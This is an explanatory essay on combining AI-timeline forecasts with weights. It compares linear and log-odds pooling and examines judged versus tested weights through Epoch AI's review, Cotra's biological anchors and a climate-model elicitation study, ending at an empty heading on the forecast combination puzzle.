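# Weighted aggregation of AI forecasts: when it is a method and when it is expert judgement

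## What it means to weight and combine forecasts

A combined forecast is a single probability or probability distribution that an analyst computes from several forecasts of the same thing. Economists and meteorologists have combined forecasts for decades. In a weighted combination, each source (any person, survey, platform or model that supplies a forecast) has a weight, which is its share of influence on the result, and the weights sum to one. Forecasts about advanced AI seem well suited to combination because there are many of them and they disagree by decades.

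The forecasts also come from different kinds of sources. Expert surveys ask AI researchers for probabilities or dates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, gives 2047 as the median date in a 2023 survey for when machines will outperform people at every task. Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus pool predictions from many volunteers and score them as questions resolve. In early 2026, the Metaculus median for artificial general intelligence was about 2033, on a less demanding definition. Compute-based models estimate how much computation a human-level system would need and project when someone could afford it. Trend extrapolation extends a measured series, such as the length of task that AI agents can complete. Individuals also publish their own dates, often after reading the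 other kinds of forecast. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, lists both a compute-based model by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, with a median of 2052, and her personal forecast, with a median of 2040.

Most of these forecasts are timelines, meaning probability distributions over the date at which some defined level of AI arrives. A timeline can be drawn as a rising curve that gives, for each year, the probability that the event has happened by then, perhaps 10% by 2030 and 45% by 2050. The median is the year in which the curve crosses 50%. The curve need not reach 100%, since the event may never happen. To combine two timelines, an analyst can combine their probabilities year by year.

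### Two rules for averaging

The linear pool is the weighted average of the sources' probabilities. With probabilities p₁ to pₙ and weights w₁ to wₙ, the combined probability is

p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

The geometric mean of odds works on odds instead. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, o = p / (1 − p), so a probability of 60% means odds of 1.5. The analyst averages the logarithms of the odds and converts back:

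ln o = w₁ ln o₁ + w₂ ln o₂ + … + wₙ ln oₙ, and then p = o / (1 + o)

Suppose source A puts the probability of some AI milestone by 2040 at 10% and source B puts it at 60%. At equal weights the linear pool is (10% + 60%) / 2 = 35%. For the other rule, the odds are 1/9 and 1.5, their geometric mean is the square root of 1/6, or about 0.41, and that converts back to 29%. Weights of 3 to 1 can favour either source:

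| Weights, A to B | Linear pool | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 35.0% | 29.0% |
| 3 to 1 | 22.5% | 17.6% |
| 1 to 3 | 47.5% | 43.9% |

Here the weights matter much more than the rule. Reversing the 3-to-1 weights moves the linear pool by 25 percentage points, while switching rules moves the result by at most 6. The choice of rule matters more when one source is very confident. If A's forecast were 0.1% instead of 10%, the equal-weight linear pool would fall only to 30%, but the geometric mean of odds would fall to 3.7%. At 0.01%, the linear pool would still be 30%, but the geometric mean of odds would give 1.2%. A forecast of exactly zero makes the geometric result zero, whatever the other sources forecast.

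When the forecasts are whole timelines, one can also average dates instead of probabilities: take the year in which each curve reaches 10%, average those years, and do the same for 50% and other levels. *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* (2026) describes the result, a quantile average, as sharper than the linear pool, but the extra sharpness may not be desirable. Suppose one source puts nearly all its probability on arrival between 2030 and 2035, and another on 2070 to 2075. An equal-weight linear pool keeps both humps, with half the probability in each. The quantile average produces a single narrow hump between 2050 and 2055, a period to which both sources gave almost no probability.

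### Three things a weight can mean

The arithmetic does not determine what a weight of 0.3 means. *Allocating the weights in the linear opinion pool* (Genest and McConway, 1990) reviews rival interpretations. *An Interpretation of Weights in Linear Opinion Pooling* (Romeijn, 2020) observes that philosophers mostly take the weight as an input from outside the theory, something like trust, without analysing it further. For AI forecasts, it helps to separate three meanings, because they call for different rules.

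A weight can be the probability that a model's assumptions are right. Suppose an analyst has several models and believes that exactly one of them is correct. Elementary probability theory then fixes the combination:

P(event) = P(model 1 is right) × P(event if model 1 is right) + … + P(model n is right) × P(event if model n is right)

That is the linear pool, and it leaves the analyst no choice of rule. Someone who gives A's model a 75% chance of being the right one, and B's model the other 25%, should believe 22.5%, not the 17.6% in the table. The forum post *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives a similar example, in which two experts offer 1% and 10% and the listener does not know which to trust. Averaging the probabilities gives 5.5%, while the geometric mean of odds gives 3.2%. Statisticians can sometimes compute weights of this kind from data. In Bayesian model averaging, each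 model's weight is its probability given the data (Koliander, El-Laham and colleagues, 2022, *Fusion of Probability Density Functions*).

The assumption that exactly one model is right is weak, because models of AI progress can all be wrong, and two of them can both be partly right. For example, a model based on the cost of computation does not rule out one based on the history of economic growth. If the weights sum to one, they also assign no probability to every listed model being wrong. An analyst can add a catch-all entry for that case, but must then make up a forecast for it.

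A weight can also express a source's expected accuracy. In this case A and B are forecasters rather than rival hypotheses. Each has already summarised a lot of evidence in one number, and both numbers may be informative at once. This is the usual argument for the geometric mean of odds. Epoch AI made the same distinction in its review of timelines, using the linear pool for models and the geometric mean of odds for people's overall judgements.

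The division is sensible, though its second half depends on what the forecasters know. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, defend geometric averaging for people who interpret the same evidence differently. When each person holds separate private evidence, they argue, any average gives too moderate a probability. Suppose three experts start from even odds, study unrelated evidence, and each arrive at 90%. Any weighted average of their forecasts is 90%. But each expert has found evidence that favours the event by 9 to 1, so their combined evidence favours it by 729 to 1, which gives a probability of about 99.9%. People who forecast AI presumably fall between these cases, since they read many of the same papers. Dependence, the degree to which sources share data, assumptions or errors, therefore matters for the choice of rule as well as for the weights.

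Romeijn shows that, at least for two peers and one proposition, the weights in a linear pool can also be read as measures of accuracy, which makes trust in a peer something one could estimate. Under his modelling assumptions, the weight one peer should give the other equals the probability that the other would vote for the proposition if it is true, minus the probability that they would vote for it if it is false. A colleague who would vote yes 80% of the time when the answer is yes, and 30% of the time when it is no, gets a weight of 0.5.

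Finally, a weight can be a coefficient that minimises the error of the combination. The analyst takes past forecasts with known outcomes, picks a measure of error, and computes the weights that would have minimised it. Each weight depends on what a forecast adds to the others as well as on its own accuracy, so it should not be read as a mark for quality. Suppose A and B each estimate some quantity without bias, and B's typical error is twice A's. If their errors are uncorrelated, the best weights are 80% for A and 20% for B, and the combination is more accurate than A alone. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the best weight for B is zero, because B adds nothing to A even though it is as accurate as before. The same thing happens when full probability distributions are combined. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) reports a finding by Geweke and Amisano that clearly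 inferior models can substantially improve a pool, and that a model's weight does not indicate how much the model contributes to the pool's score.

Under this meaning, analysts can also use past data to choose the rule. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026), which combines forecasts by language models, learns coefficients from earlier forecasts for both a linear pool and a log-odds pool. The choice of rule can also depend on how error is measured. In *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, Neyman and Roughgarden (2021) match each proper scoring rule (a way of grading forecasts that rewards honest probabilities) with its own pooling rule, such as squared error with the linear pool and the logarithmic score with geometric pooling. However, *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of fifty years of research, warns that good weights for probability forecasts are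 especially hard to find when the history is short, and recommends that analysts consider equal weights.

### What each rule keeps and what it loses

Both rules preserve unanimity, which means that if all sources give the same forecast, the combined forecast is the same too. The linear pool also has eventwise independence, which means that the combined probability of an event depends only on the probabilities the sources assign to that event. Dietrich and List set out the theorem that, with more than two possible outcomes, only linear pools have both properties.

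The geometric rule lacks eventwise independence, and this has practical consequences for timelines. In the earlier example, A gives a 10% probability of arrival by 2040 and B gives 60%. Suppose that period is split in two, with A giving 1% to arrival by 2030 and 9% to the following decade, and B giving 40% and 20%. Geometric pooling over the three outcomes (by 2030, from 2031 to 2040, later or never) multiplies the sources' probabilities for each outcome, takes square roots and rescales the results to sum to one. The split lowers the pooled probability of arrival by 2040 from 29.0% to 24.8%, even though neither source's probability for that event has changed. The linear pool gives 35% either way.

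That stability requires each source to keep the same weight for every event. Trusting the trend-watchers for the next few years and another source for the long run can produce an impossible forecast. For example, if B gets all the weight for 2030 and A gets all the weight for 2040, the combined forecast is 40% by 2030 but only 10% by 2040.

The linear pool handles new evidence worse than the geometric mean of odds, because its result depends on whether the forecasts are updated before or after pooling. Suppose a new result is three times as likely if the milestone will arrive by 2040 as if it will not. Each source should triple its odds, which moves A to 25% and B to 81.8%, and their linear pool is then 53.4%. An analyst who pooled first and then tripled the odds of the 35% would get 61.8%. The geometric mean of odds gives 55.1% in either order. Theorists call this property external Bayesianity.

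The linear pool also tends to be too cautious. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) cites a proof that, under stated conditions, a linear pool of different forecasts is overdispersed (too spread out) if each forecast is well calibrated, meaning that events given 70% happen about 70% of the time. *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025) relies on a related result for distributions over the time of an event, the form AI timelines take. However, Pettigrew (2017), in *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree*, notes that an argument from accuracy favours linear over geometric pooling. Koliander and colleagues conclude that no pooling function is universally accepted or uniformly best.

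### Judged, rule-based and tested weights

Combining forecasts therefore involves at least four choices: the sources, the target, the weights and the rule. The target is the exact event or quantity being forecast, including its definition and date, and it can affect the result more than the other three choices. In the 2023 survey, a change of definition alone moved the median by 69 years, as Sarma and colleagues point out. Choosing the sources also sets weights, because leaving a source out gives it a weight of zero and including two versions of the same model counts it twice. If A had a near-copy that also forecast 10%, adding it to the equal-weight linear pool would lower the combined forecast from 35% to 27%.

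Weights fall into three grades according to how far someone else can check them. Judged weights come directly from opinion. An analyst reads A and B, finds A more convincing, and weights them 3 to 1. Another analyst may choose 1 to 2, and no calculation will show which of them made a mistake. Rule-based weights come from data by a stated procedure, so a second person with the same data gets the same numbers. For instance, an analyst could weight each source in inverse proportion to its average squared error on its last fifty resolved questions. Tested weights come from a rule that has also been tried on outcomes not used to set them. The analyst fits the weights on those fifty questions, freezes them, and checks whether the combination beats a plain average on the next fifty.

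These categories differ by degree, because someone still has to judge which fifty questions count and how to measure error. Genest and McConway examined weights that an analyst updates by Bayes' rule as evidence arrives, and proved a result about the importance of choosing the starting weights carefully. Reproducible weights are also not necessarily accurate. For example, anyone could reproduce weights based on the alphabetical order of the sources' names, but that order has nothing to do with how well the sources forecast.

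Expert judgement can also be measured. A panel can write down its weights before a batch of questions resolves, and anyone can then score its weighted forecasts against equally weighted ones. A panel that did better than equal weights over a few hundred questions would deserve more attention than an elegant formula that nobody had tried. But it could not yet show success in forecasting the arrival of general AI, where experts "necessarily lack track records", as Sarma and colleagues put it.

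## Weights set openly by judgement

Even without track records, someone who reads several timelines will trust some more than others. The case for judged weights is that people weight sources this way anyway, and it is better to do it with explicit numbers. If an analyst writes down 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, colleagues can dispute those weights. They can change the 0.5 to 0.2, recalculate, and see whether the disagreement affects the result. They can't do this if the analyst only concludes that the 2050s look most likely, because the weights behind that conclusion are unstated.

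Judgement can also account for factors that there is no data to put into a formula. When staff at Epoch AI weighted a set of timelines, they gave little weight to a model of brain emulation, partly because its projections of computing power had not come true, and partly because current AI progress has little to do with emulating brains. A rule based on past errors might have reduced the model's weight for the failed projections, but not for its limited relevance.

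### Epoch AI's 2023 review

The review covers ten published timelines to transformative or general AI, which Epoch AI sorted into two groups. Five of them are the output of explicit models:

- Ajeya Cotra's compute-based model, known as biological anchors, takes its estimates of the computation required from nature, for example from the human brain.
- Tom Davidson's semi-informative priors treat the history of AI research as a run of failed attempts and ask how likely the next attempts are to succeed.
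- An insights-based model guesses what fraction of the necessary discoveries researchers have already made, then extends the historical rate of discovery.
- The brain emulation model asks when hardware, funding, scanning and neuroscience will all be good enough to simulate a human brain.
- A model of phase transitions looks at how often the world economy has jumped to a faster mode of growth.

Cotra's model and the brain emulation model are based on the details of the technology (an "inside view"), while the other three are based on broad historical rates (an "outside view").

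The judgement-based group consists of forecasts made without explicit models: AI Impacts' 2022 survey of 738 machine learning researchers, the Metaculus forecast as of October 2022, a forecast by eight members of Samotsvety (a team of forecasters with strong records), and the personal forecasts of Cotra and of Holden Karnofsky, who has written a series of essays on AI timelines.

Eight staff members then weighted each forecast. For a model, the weight was their judgement of how likely its assumptions and methodology were to be essentially accurate. For a forecaster or group, it was how likely they were to be well calibrated on this problem. Epoch AI averaged the eight weights.

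| Timeline | Probability by 2050 | Median | Average weight | Range of weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Model-based** | | | | |
| Biological anchors | 47% | 2052 | 0.50 | 0.14–0.83 |
| Semi-informative priors | 11% | after 2100 | 0.28 | 0.08–0.50 |
| Insights-based model | 8% | after 3000 | 0.03 | 0–0.15 |
| Brain emulation | 25% | 2064 | 0.03 | 0–0.07 |
| Phase transitions | 8% | after 2100 | 0.16 | 0.04–0.29 |
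| **Judgement-based** | | | | |
| AI Impacts survey | 40% | 2059 | 0.08 | 0.01–0.18 |
| Metaculus | 63% | 2039 | 0.23 | 0.14–0.40 |
| Samotsvety | 60% | 2043 | 0.40 | 0.24–0.55 |
| Cotra, personal | 60% | 2040 | 0.17 | 0.05–0.47 |
| Karnofsky, personal | 44% | 2060 | 0.12 | 0.02–0.25 |

Epoch AI combined the models with a linear pool, treating each weight as the probability that the model's assumptions are right. It combined the judgement-based forecasts with the geometric mean of odds, which it considered good forecasting practice for all-things-considered views. The combined models gave a 27% probability by 2050 and a median of 2089, while the combined judgement-based forecasts gave 57% and a median of 2045.

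All eight staff members gave most of their weight to biological anchors and semi-informative priors together, and differed mainly over whether they preferred the inside or the outside view. In the judgement-based group, they knew and trusted Samotsvety and Metaculus but disagreed more about the AI Impacts survey, to which only 17% of the invited researchers had replied.

Epoch AI warned that the sources define transformative or general AI differently and that readers should not take the weights as exact probabilities. Most of the sources also published only a few points on their curves, so the staff filled in the rest by fitting a gamma distribution, a standard family of smooth curves, which also required judgement. Karnofsky had given a chance of more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060, and about two thirds by 2100. The staff fitted his curve to the last two figures and ignored the first.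 The fitted curve gives a 24% chance by 2030, which is consistent with his first figure but higher than its wording suggests.

### Recalculating the 2050 figures

Because the review includes every respondent's weights, anyone can redo the sums. For the models in 2050, the averaged weights give

0.50 × 47% + 0.28 × 11% + 0.03 × 8% + 0.03 × 25% + 0.16 × 8% ≈ 29%

The review's 27% differs because it comes from the fitted curves rather than the published points. The effect of the fitting is clearer at 2030, where the review's combined probability is 8%, equal to the highest of the five sources, while the published points average about 6%. The averaged weights also differ slightly from the plain averages of the eight individual weights, which are 0.52 rather than 0.50 for biological anchors and 0.14 rather than 0.16 for phase transitions. Using the plain averages would raise the 2050 figure only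 to 30%.

Using different respondents' weights has a much larger effect. The next table shows the results with equal weights and with the weights of the respondents whose weightings give the lowest and highest results in each group. It includes both pooling rules for both groups.

| Probability by 2050 | Linear pool | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| **Model-based** | | |
| Averaged weights | 29% | 24% |
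| Equal weights | 20% | 16% |
| Lowest respondent | 16% | 13% |
| Highest respondent | 41% | 39% |
| **Judgement-based** | | |
| Averaged weights | 57% | 57% |
| Equal weights | 53% | 53% |
| Lowest respondent | 54% | 54% |
| Highest respondent | 59% | 59% |

Eight colleagues at one organisation gave the same five models weights that imply figures from 16% to 41%. Four of the eight figures fall between 25% and 28%. In the judgement-based group, the whole range is about five points.

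The staff agreed no better on the judgement-based sources. Respondent 1 gave Samotsvety a weight of 0.55 and Cotra's personal forecast 0.15, while respondent 3 gave them 0.24 and 0.47. Yet both respondents' weights give 58%, because Samotsvety and Cotra both forecast 60%. In a linear pool, moving weight from one source to another changes the result by the amount moved times the gap between their probabilities. Moving 0.1 from biological anchors to phase transitions lowers the result by 0.1 × (47 − 8) = 3.9 percentage points, while moving 0.1 from Samotsvety to Cotra leaves it unchanged.

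In the model-based group, nearly all the variation in the pooled probability comes from the weight on biological anchors, so setting the five weights is close to making a single judgement about Cotra's model. Under the averaged weights, the other four models have a combined probability of about 11%. The pooled probability is therefore roughly 11% plus 36 percentage points times the weight on biological anchors. Raising that weight from 0.14 to 0.83 raises the pooled probability from 16% to 41%.

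Epoch AI's published timelines are more sensitive to the weights than to the choice between its two aggregation rules, although Epoch AI remarks that the method of aggregation matters more. Switching rules moves the model-based result for 2050 by about five points at the averaged weights, while switching between respondents' weights moves it by 25. For 2100, both rules give 51%, while the results from individual respondents' weights range from 33% to 69%.

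The remark is easier to defend if the alternatives include averaging dates. The insights-based model has a median after the year 3000, and two others have medians at unstated dates after 2100. Even if those three medians are as early as the review's table allows, the weighted average of the five medians is 2102, later than the linear pool's 2089. The true average could be much later, because it rises by 28 years for every century by which the median of the semi-informative priors exceeds 2100. A linear pool avoids this problem because a forecast of AI in the year 3000 and a forecast of AI in 5000 both add almost nothing to the probability by 2050.

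A reader who changes the weights may also want to change the formula. When Epoch posted the review on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter objected that brain emulation is a separate route to transformative AI, so its probability should not go into an average. If biological anchors and brain emulation described two independent routes, the chance that at least one succeeds by 2050 would be 1 − 0.53 × 0.75, or about 60%, compared with 36% for their equally weighted average. Someone replied that several of the other models, such as the outside-view ones, already allow for brain emulation implicitly. That is reasonable, but it also means that the five models overlap, while the argument for the linear pool assumes they are exclusive alternatives.

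Another commenter pointed out that the combined medians for the models and the judgement-based forecasts are 44 years apart, and asked how much weight each group deserves. The review doesn't assign weights to the two groups. Weighting them equally would give a 42% probability by 2050, but that figure would be hard to interpret. Epoch AI describes the models as material for forming a prior and the judgement-based forecasts as closer to a final view. Forecasters who have read Cotra's report have already taken it into account, so averaging their forecasts with hers would count it twice.

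### Weights inside the models

The weights in Epoch AI's table sit on top of other weights. Cotra's model is itself a weighted combination of hypotheses about how much computation it takes to train a transformative system. An explainer by Epoch AI lists six:

- The evolution anchor uses all the computation performed over evolution since the first neurons.
- The lifetime anchor uses what a human brain performs between birth and the age of 32.
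- Three neural network anchors start from the processing power of the brain and apply scaling laws. They differ in "effective horizon length", which is roughly how much data it takes to tell whether a change to the system has helped.
- The genome anchor takes its number of parameters from the human genome.

Cotra gave these six hypotheses a combined weight of 90% and reserved the remaining 10% for the possibility that all of them greatly underestimate the computation required. This catch-all is one-sided, because no weight is reserved for the possibility that they all overestimate it. The lifetime anchor has a weight of 5%, according to a textbook by CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety. Since Epoch AI's staff gave the whole model a weight of 0.50, the lifetime anchor has about 2.5% of the influence on their combined model-based forecast.

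In CeSIA's figures, the anchors span about nine orders of magnitude, from about 10²⁸ operations for the lifetime anchor to about 10³⁷ for the neural network anchor with the longest horizon. Critics concentrated on the anchors for this reason. But Astral Codex Ten's retrospective *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) concludes that the anchor weights mattered little. The highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel, and keeping only the most plausible one (a human brain with a horizon of hours to days) barely changes the forecast.

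The forecast date depends far more on the growth rate of effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) than on the compute requirement. The same post puts the growth that Cotra expected at a factor of about 3.6 a year, so a tenfold error in the requirement moves the date by only about 1.8 years. The post puts the total increase needed at twelve factors of ten. That takes about 22 years at Cotra's rate, but about 12 years at 10.7 times a year, the rate that the post takes from more recent Epoch AI data. (Both calculations assume constant growth.) Most of the gap between the two rates came from algorithmic progress, which Cotra had put at about 30% a year but was about 200% a year in the newer data. She had written that she had done "very little research" on that input.

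The finding that the weights hardly mattered applies to weights like Cotra's, which are spread on both sides of the middle. The lifetime and long-horizon anchors differ by a factor of a billion, or 16 years of growth at 3.6 times a year, so putting all the weight on either one would give a very different date. Still, this case suggests that open weights don't always expose the important judgements. The anchor weights drew plenty of argument, but a single growth rate with no weights attached caused most of the error.

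### Judged starting weights, updated by rule

In Davidson's model, the analyst sets weights on several forecasting rules by judgement, then updates them by Bayes' theorem, which multiplies each rule's weight by the probability the rule gave to what actually happened. The rules are based on Laplace's rule of succession, under which the chance that the next trial succeeds after n failures in a row is 1/(n + 2). Laplace's rule gives a 50% chance of success on the first trial, which is absurd for AI research, so Davidson considered similar rules with lower starting chances. In simplified form, such a rule gives the next trial a 1/(m + n) chance of success, where 1/m is the chance on the first trial.

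In this example, the optimistic rule starts at 1 in 100 and the pessimistic rule at 1 in 1,000, both invented numbers. Each trial is one calendar year, counted from 1956, when the field of AI began. By 2020 there had been 64 failures. The probability of that run was 61% under the optimistic rule and 94% under the pessimistic rule. An analyst who began with equal weights should now put 39% on the optimistic rule, and one who began with 80% on it should now put 72%.

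The update is entirely rule-based, and anyone can check it. But the evidence is weak because both rules made a long run of failures likely, so the two analysts still disagree widely. Davidson concentrated on the chance of success by 2036 given none by 2020, which the first analyst puts at 4.4% and the second at 6.9%. This illustrates Genest and McConway's point about choosing starting weights carefully. Davidson also had to choose the start date and decide what counts as a trial (a year, a month or a researcher-year), and Epoch AI reports that he examined how these choices affected the results.

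### Changing the inputs instead of weighting the outputs

Some forecasters think people should not apply their judgement by weighting the outputs of models. Cotra released her model as Python code in 2020 with *Draft report on AI timelines*, a post in which she warned that many of the inputs were still in flux. She also linked the model to a platform where people could see one another's estimates for the inputs. A reviewer on the post's page argued that people should enter their own beliefs into her framework, extend it where it leaves something out, and then adjust the result for whatever remains, rather than make the mistake of averaging her answer with, say, an extrapolation of economic growth. For example, someone who thinks data is the real bottleneck can raise the training requirement and replace the trend in algorithms with one in data collection.

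The advantage is that people then disagree about something in the world, such as how fast algorithms improve. A weight of 0.4 on a model is harder to argue about, because it combines every doubt about the model's assumptions into one number. The disadvantage is that everyone's forecast uses the structure of one model, so an error in that structure will affect them all.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, publishes a quantitative model alongside forecasts under its members' own names. In an update for the first quarter of 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his forecast by a similar amount. The milestone is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

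The group's reasons included switching to a new version of the time horizon data from METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete, and adding newly evaluated models. Outsiders can examine data changes like these more easily than a general shift in opinion. But replacing one version of a series with another is still a weighting decision, because it gives the old version a weight of zero. When a forecaster adjusts a model's output by hand, others can check the adjustment only if the forecaster states the original output and the adjustment separately.

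### Twelve experts weight climate and river models

Epoch AI asked its staff for weights once and averaged the answers. *Use of expert elicitation to assign weights to climate and hydrological models* (Sebok, Henriksen and colleagues, 2022) describes a more elaborate procedure and shows how much such weights can depend on how people are asked for them.

Six climate modellers weighted seven climate models for each of five European sites. Six hydrological modellers weighted three models of water flow at each of three sites, in Denmark, France and Spain. Each weight represented the probability that a model would correctly predict future change, and the weights at each site had to sum to one.

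The procedure had three stages. First, each expert read a document about the models and their past performance and filled in a questionnaire alone. It asked them to assess and rank the models before giving any probabilities. Next, at an online workshop in 2020, the experts discussed the anonymous results and then filled in the questionnaire again. Finally, each group had to agree on one set of weights. (One hydrologist left before this stage, partly because the workshop had added nothing useful to the written material.)

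The hydrologists agreed fairly easily on unequal weights. They chose 0.38, 0.35 and 0.27 for the Danish site, and a nearly equal 0.35, 0.35 and 0.30 for the French site. The weights for the Spanish site changed the most. The first-round medians were 0.45 for a model called SWAT and 0.42 for one called WiMMed, and the final weights were 0.30 for SWAT, 0.45 for WiMMed and 0.25 for the third model. An expert with more experience of the area had explained their own weights in detail, and the group chose weights close to those.

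Most of the climate modellers, by contrast, gave unequal weights individually but agreed on equal weights as a group. For the Danish site, the median individual weights in the first round ranged from 0.09 to 0.21. One expert gave zero to all seven models at the two Spanish sites. The group gave every model 0.14, or one seventh, at every site. They had discussed at length giving less weight to models with temperature errors at sites where snow matters, but decided that the observations were too weak, and one of them said "we only have our gut feeling".

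Sebok and colleagues offer several explanations. Many climate scientists already favour treating models equally, and one member of the group had weighted them equally from the start. Some experts also thought the material in front of them had little relevance to the question. Hydrologists, by contrast, routinely tune their models to observations and are used to ranking them. Even so, they wondered whether they were giving similar weights because the models were equally good or because they could not tell the models apart, and a reader cannot tell which from a weight of 0.33.

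The hydrologists' weights were fairly stable from stage to stage, and Sebok and colleagues conclude that expert elicitation suits hydrological models. Stable weights are evidence of agreement, but they would also result if all the experts deferred to the same colleague. The study did not test whether the weighted models predicted better.

The climate result is more relevant to AI timelines, where forecasters also lack observations that could distinguish between the models. If the organisers had stopped after the second round, they could have published unequal weights that the same experts declined to support a day later. Epoch AI's published weights come from individual answers like those in the second round. A group discussion might have left the weights unchanged, pulled them towards the most confident participant's view, or made them equal.

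### When the weights follow the answer

The main objection to judged weights is that they may reflect the answer already favoured by the person setting them. Anyone who weights published timelines can see which ones are short, so someone who already believes there is a 40% chance of transformative AI by 2050 can give biological anchors a weight of 0.8, obtain 40%, and present the belief as the output of a method. This can happen without dishonesty, because people find an argument more convincing when they like its conclusion.

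It's impossible to tell from Epoch AI's data whether this happened. Staff who gave more weight to biological anchors also tended to give more to Cotra's personal forecast, but she derived that forecast from the same model, so the pattern could have a legitimate explanation. Familiarity may also have affected the weights, since the two models given the most weight are the two for which Epoch AI had already published explainers. Staff may have trusted these models because they had studied them closely, or chosen to study them because the models were the best available.

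*Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* gives clearer evidence of weights set by judgement. Its author put new weights on Cotra's anchors and adjusted the weights until the final distribution looked right. The author says that the exact weights in this personal estimate are not very meaningful, because they also had to cover things the model leaves out, such as pandemics, wars and economic disruption, and that readers should mostly ignore them and look only at the final distribution.

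Readers can have the same suspicion about a model's other inputs. In a discussion of Cotra's report on Astral Codex Ten, a commenter noted that she listed about five changes to the model when she later shortened her timelines, and that none was simply a faster rate of algorithmic progress. The commenter took this as a sign of how much freedom the model allows, but admitted that the list could not show that social pressure had influenced the changes. An honest forecaster would also revise a forecast for several reasons after two years of new evidence.

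This objection applies equally to unstated weights, whose bias is harder to catch. When the weights are given as numbers, a critic can at least find out which conclusions depend on them. A linear pool can never fall outside the range of its sources, so no set of weights on Epoch AI's five models can put the probability of transformative AI by 2050 above 47% or below 8%. It is therefore wrong to claim that these models make it more likely than not by then, whatever the weights. A claim of 35% relies on a high weight for biological anchors, and anyone making it has to defend that weight. Karnofsky's defence of Cotra's report on his blog, Cold Takes, similarly picks out points that depend on fewer of its estimates. For example, he says that AI models will probably reach a size comparable to the human brain within a decade or so, and that even some of the most demanding anchors will probably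 become affordable this century.

A careful procedure can also make it harder to choose weights that produce a preferred answer. Sebok and colleagues warned their experts about common biases and had them assess how the models worked before assigning probabilities, though some experts still kept their first opinions. An organisation weighting AI timelines could similarly ask its staff to weight descriptions of the methods with the forecast dates removed. That would work better for an obscure model than for Cotra's, whose median most people in the field already know.

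These replies assume that each weight measures only what it is labelled as measuring. If 0.3 on an anchor means a 30% chance that the anchor is right, a reader who disagrees can change it and learn something from the result. The re-weighted anchors do not meet this condition, because a reader who thinks the lifetime anchor deserves more weight cannot raise the number without also shrinking the author's allowance for pandemics and wars.

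## The case for equal weights

Equal weights prevent an analyst from adjusting the weights until the answer looks right. But the main argument for them is their record. Economists have tried for more than fifty years to beat the plain average of a set of forecasts, and have often failed. Defenders of equal weights conclude that sources should count equally until another rule has predicted better on outcomes that were not used to set it. Researchers who develop new combination methods accept much the same standard. *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* (2026), for example, describes the equal-weight average as the benchmark that the field expects any weighting scheme to beat.

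### The best weight for two sources

The argument starts from a formula for unequal weights, which John Bates and Clive Granger published in 1969. Suppose A and B forecast the same quantity and neither is biased, so each one's errors average out to zero. The errors have standard deviations σ₁ for A and σ₂ for B, and a correlation of ρ. If A gets weight w and B gets 1 − w, the variance of the combined error is

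V = w²σ₁² + (1 − w)²σ₂² + 2w(1 − w)ρσ₁σ₂

Plotted against w, this is a U-shaped curve. Setting its slope to zero gives the weight at the bottom:

w* = (σ₂² − ρσ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

Let A's errors have a standard deviation of 1 and B's 1.2, with a correlation of 0.5. Then ρσ₁σ₂ is 0.6, and the best weight on A is 0.84 / 1.24, or about 0.68. The table compares this weight with others an analyst might use.

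| How the analyst sets the weight | Weight on A | Variance of the combined error |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Best weight | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| Formula with the correlation ignored | 0.59 | 0.88 |
| Equal weights | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| Formula with the correlation put at 0.8 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Formula with A and B mixed up | 0.32 | 1.03 |

B is the worse source, but including it helps because its errors partly cancel A's. A plain average provides most of that benefit. It cuts the variance from 1.00 for A alone to 0.91, and weights based on perfect knowledge of the error statistics would cut it only to 0.87.

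Any weight on A between 0.50 and about 0.85 beats equal weights. Someone who knows which source is better and keeps its weight within that range will therefore gain a little, but someone who mistakes the worse source for the better one will do worse than A alone. This applies to both judged and estimated weights.

The table also shows why forecasters often leave the correlation out of the formula and weight each source by the inverse of its error variance. Leaving it out loses only 0.01 here, while overestimating it loses 0.08. If the analyst put the correlation at 0.9, the formula would give A a weight of 1.29 and B a weight of −0.29. *The forecast combination puzzle* (Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues, 2016) shows that one weight turns negative when the correlation exceeds the ratio of the smaller standard deviation to the larger, which is 0.83 here. Negative weights can produce impossible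 probabilities. With A at 10% and B at 60%, these weights would give a combined probability of about −4%.

### What it costs to estimate a weight

In practice nobody knows the two standard deviations or the correlation, so the analyst has to estimate the weight from past errors. The variance rises with the square of the distance from the best weight:

V = 0.87 + 1.24 × (w − 0.68)²

The 1.24 is the variance of the difference between the two forecasts. An estimated weight will be too high in some samples and too low in others, and both errors make the forecast worse. Claeskens and colleagues show that if the estimated weight is independent of the forecasts, the added variance is the variance of the weight times the variance of the difference between the forecasts. In this example, a weight that is right on average gives a worse forecast than equal weights if its standard deviation is more than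 0.18.

*Combining Forecasts - On Why Averaging beats Optimal Linear Weights* (Elliott and Liao, 2025) uses the approximation that, even in conditions that suit regression, estimating weights for m sources from T past outcomes raises the expected squared error by a fraction of (m − 1)/T. The best weights above improve on equal weights by about 4.5%, so an analyst with two sources needs 23 past outcomes before estimated weights beat equal weights. With ten sources and the same possible gain, the analyst needs about 200.

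### The forecast combination puzzle

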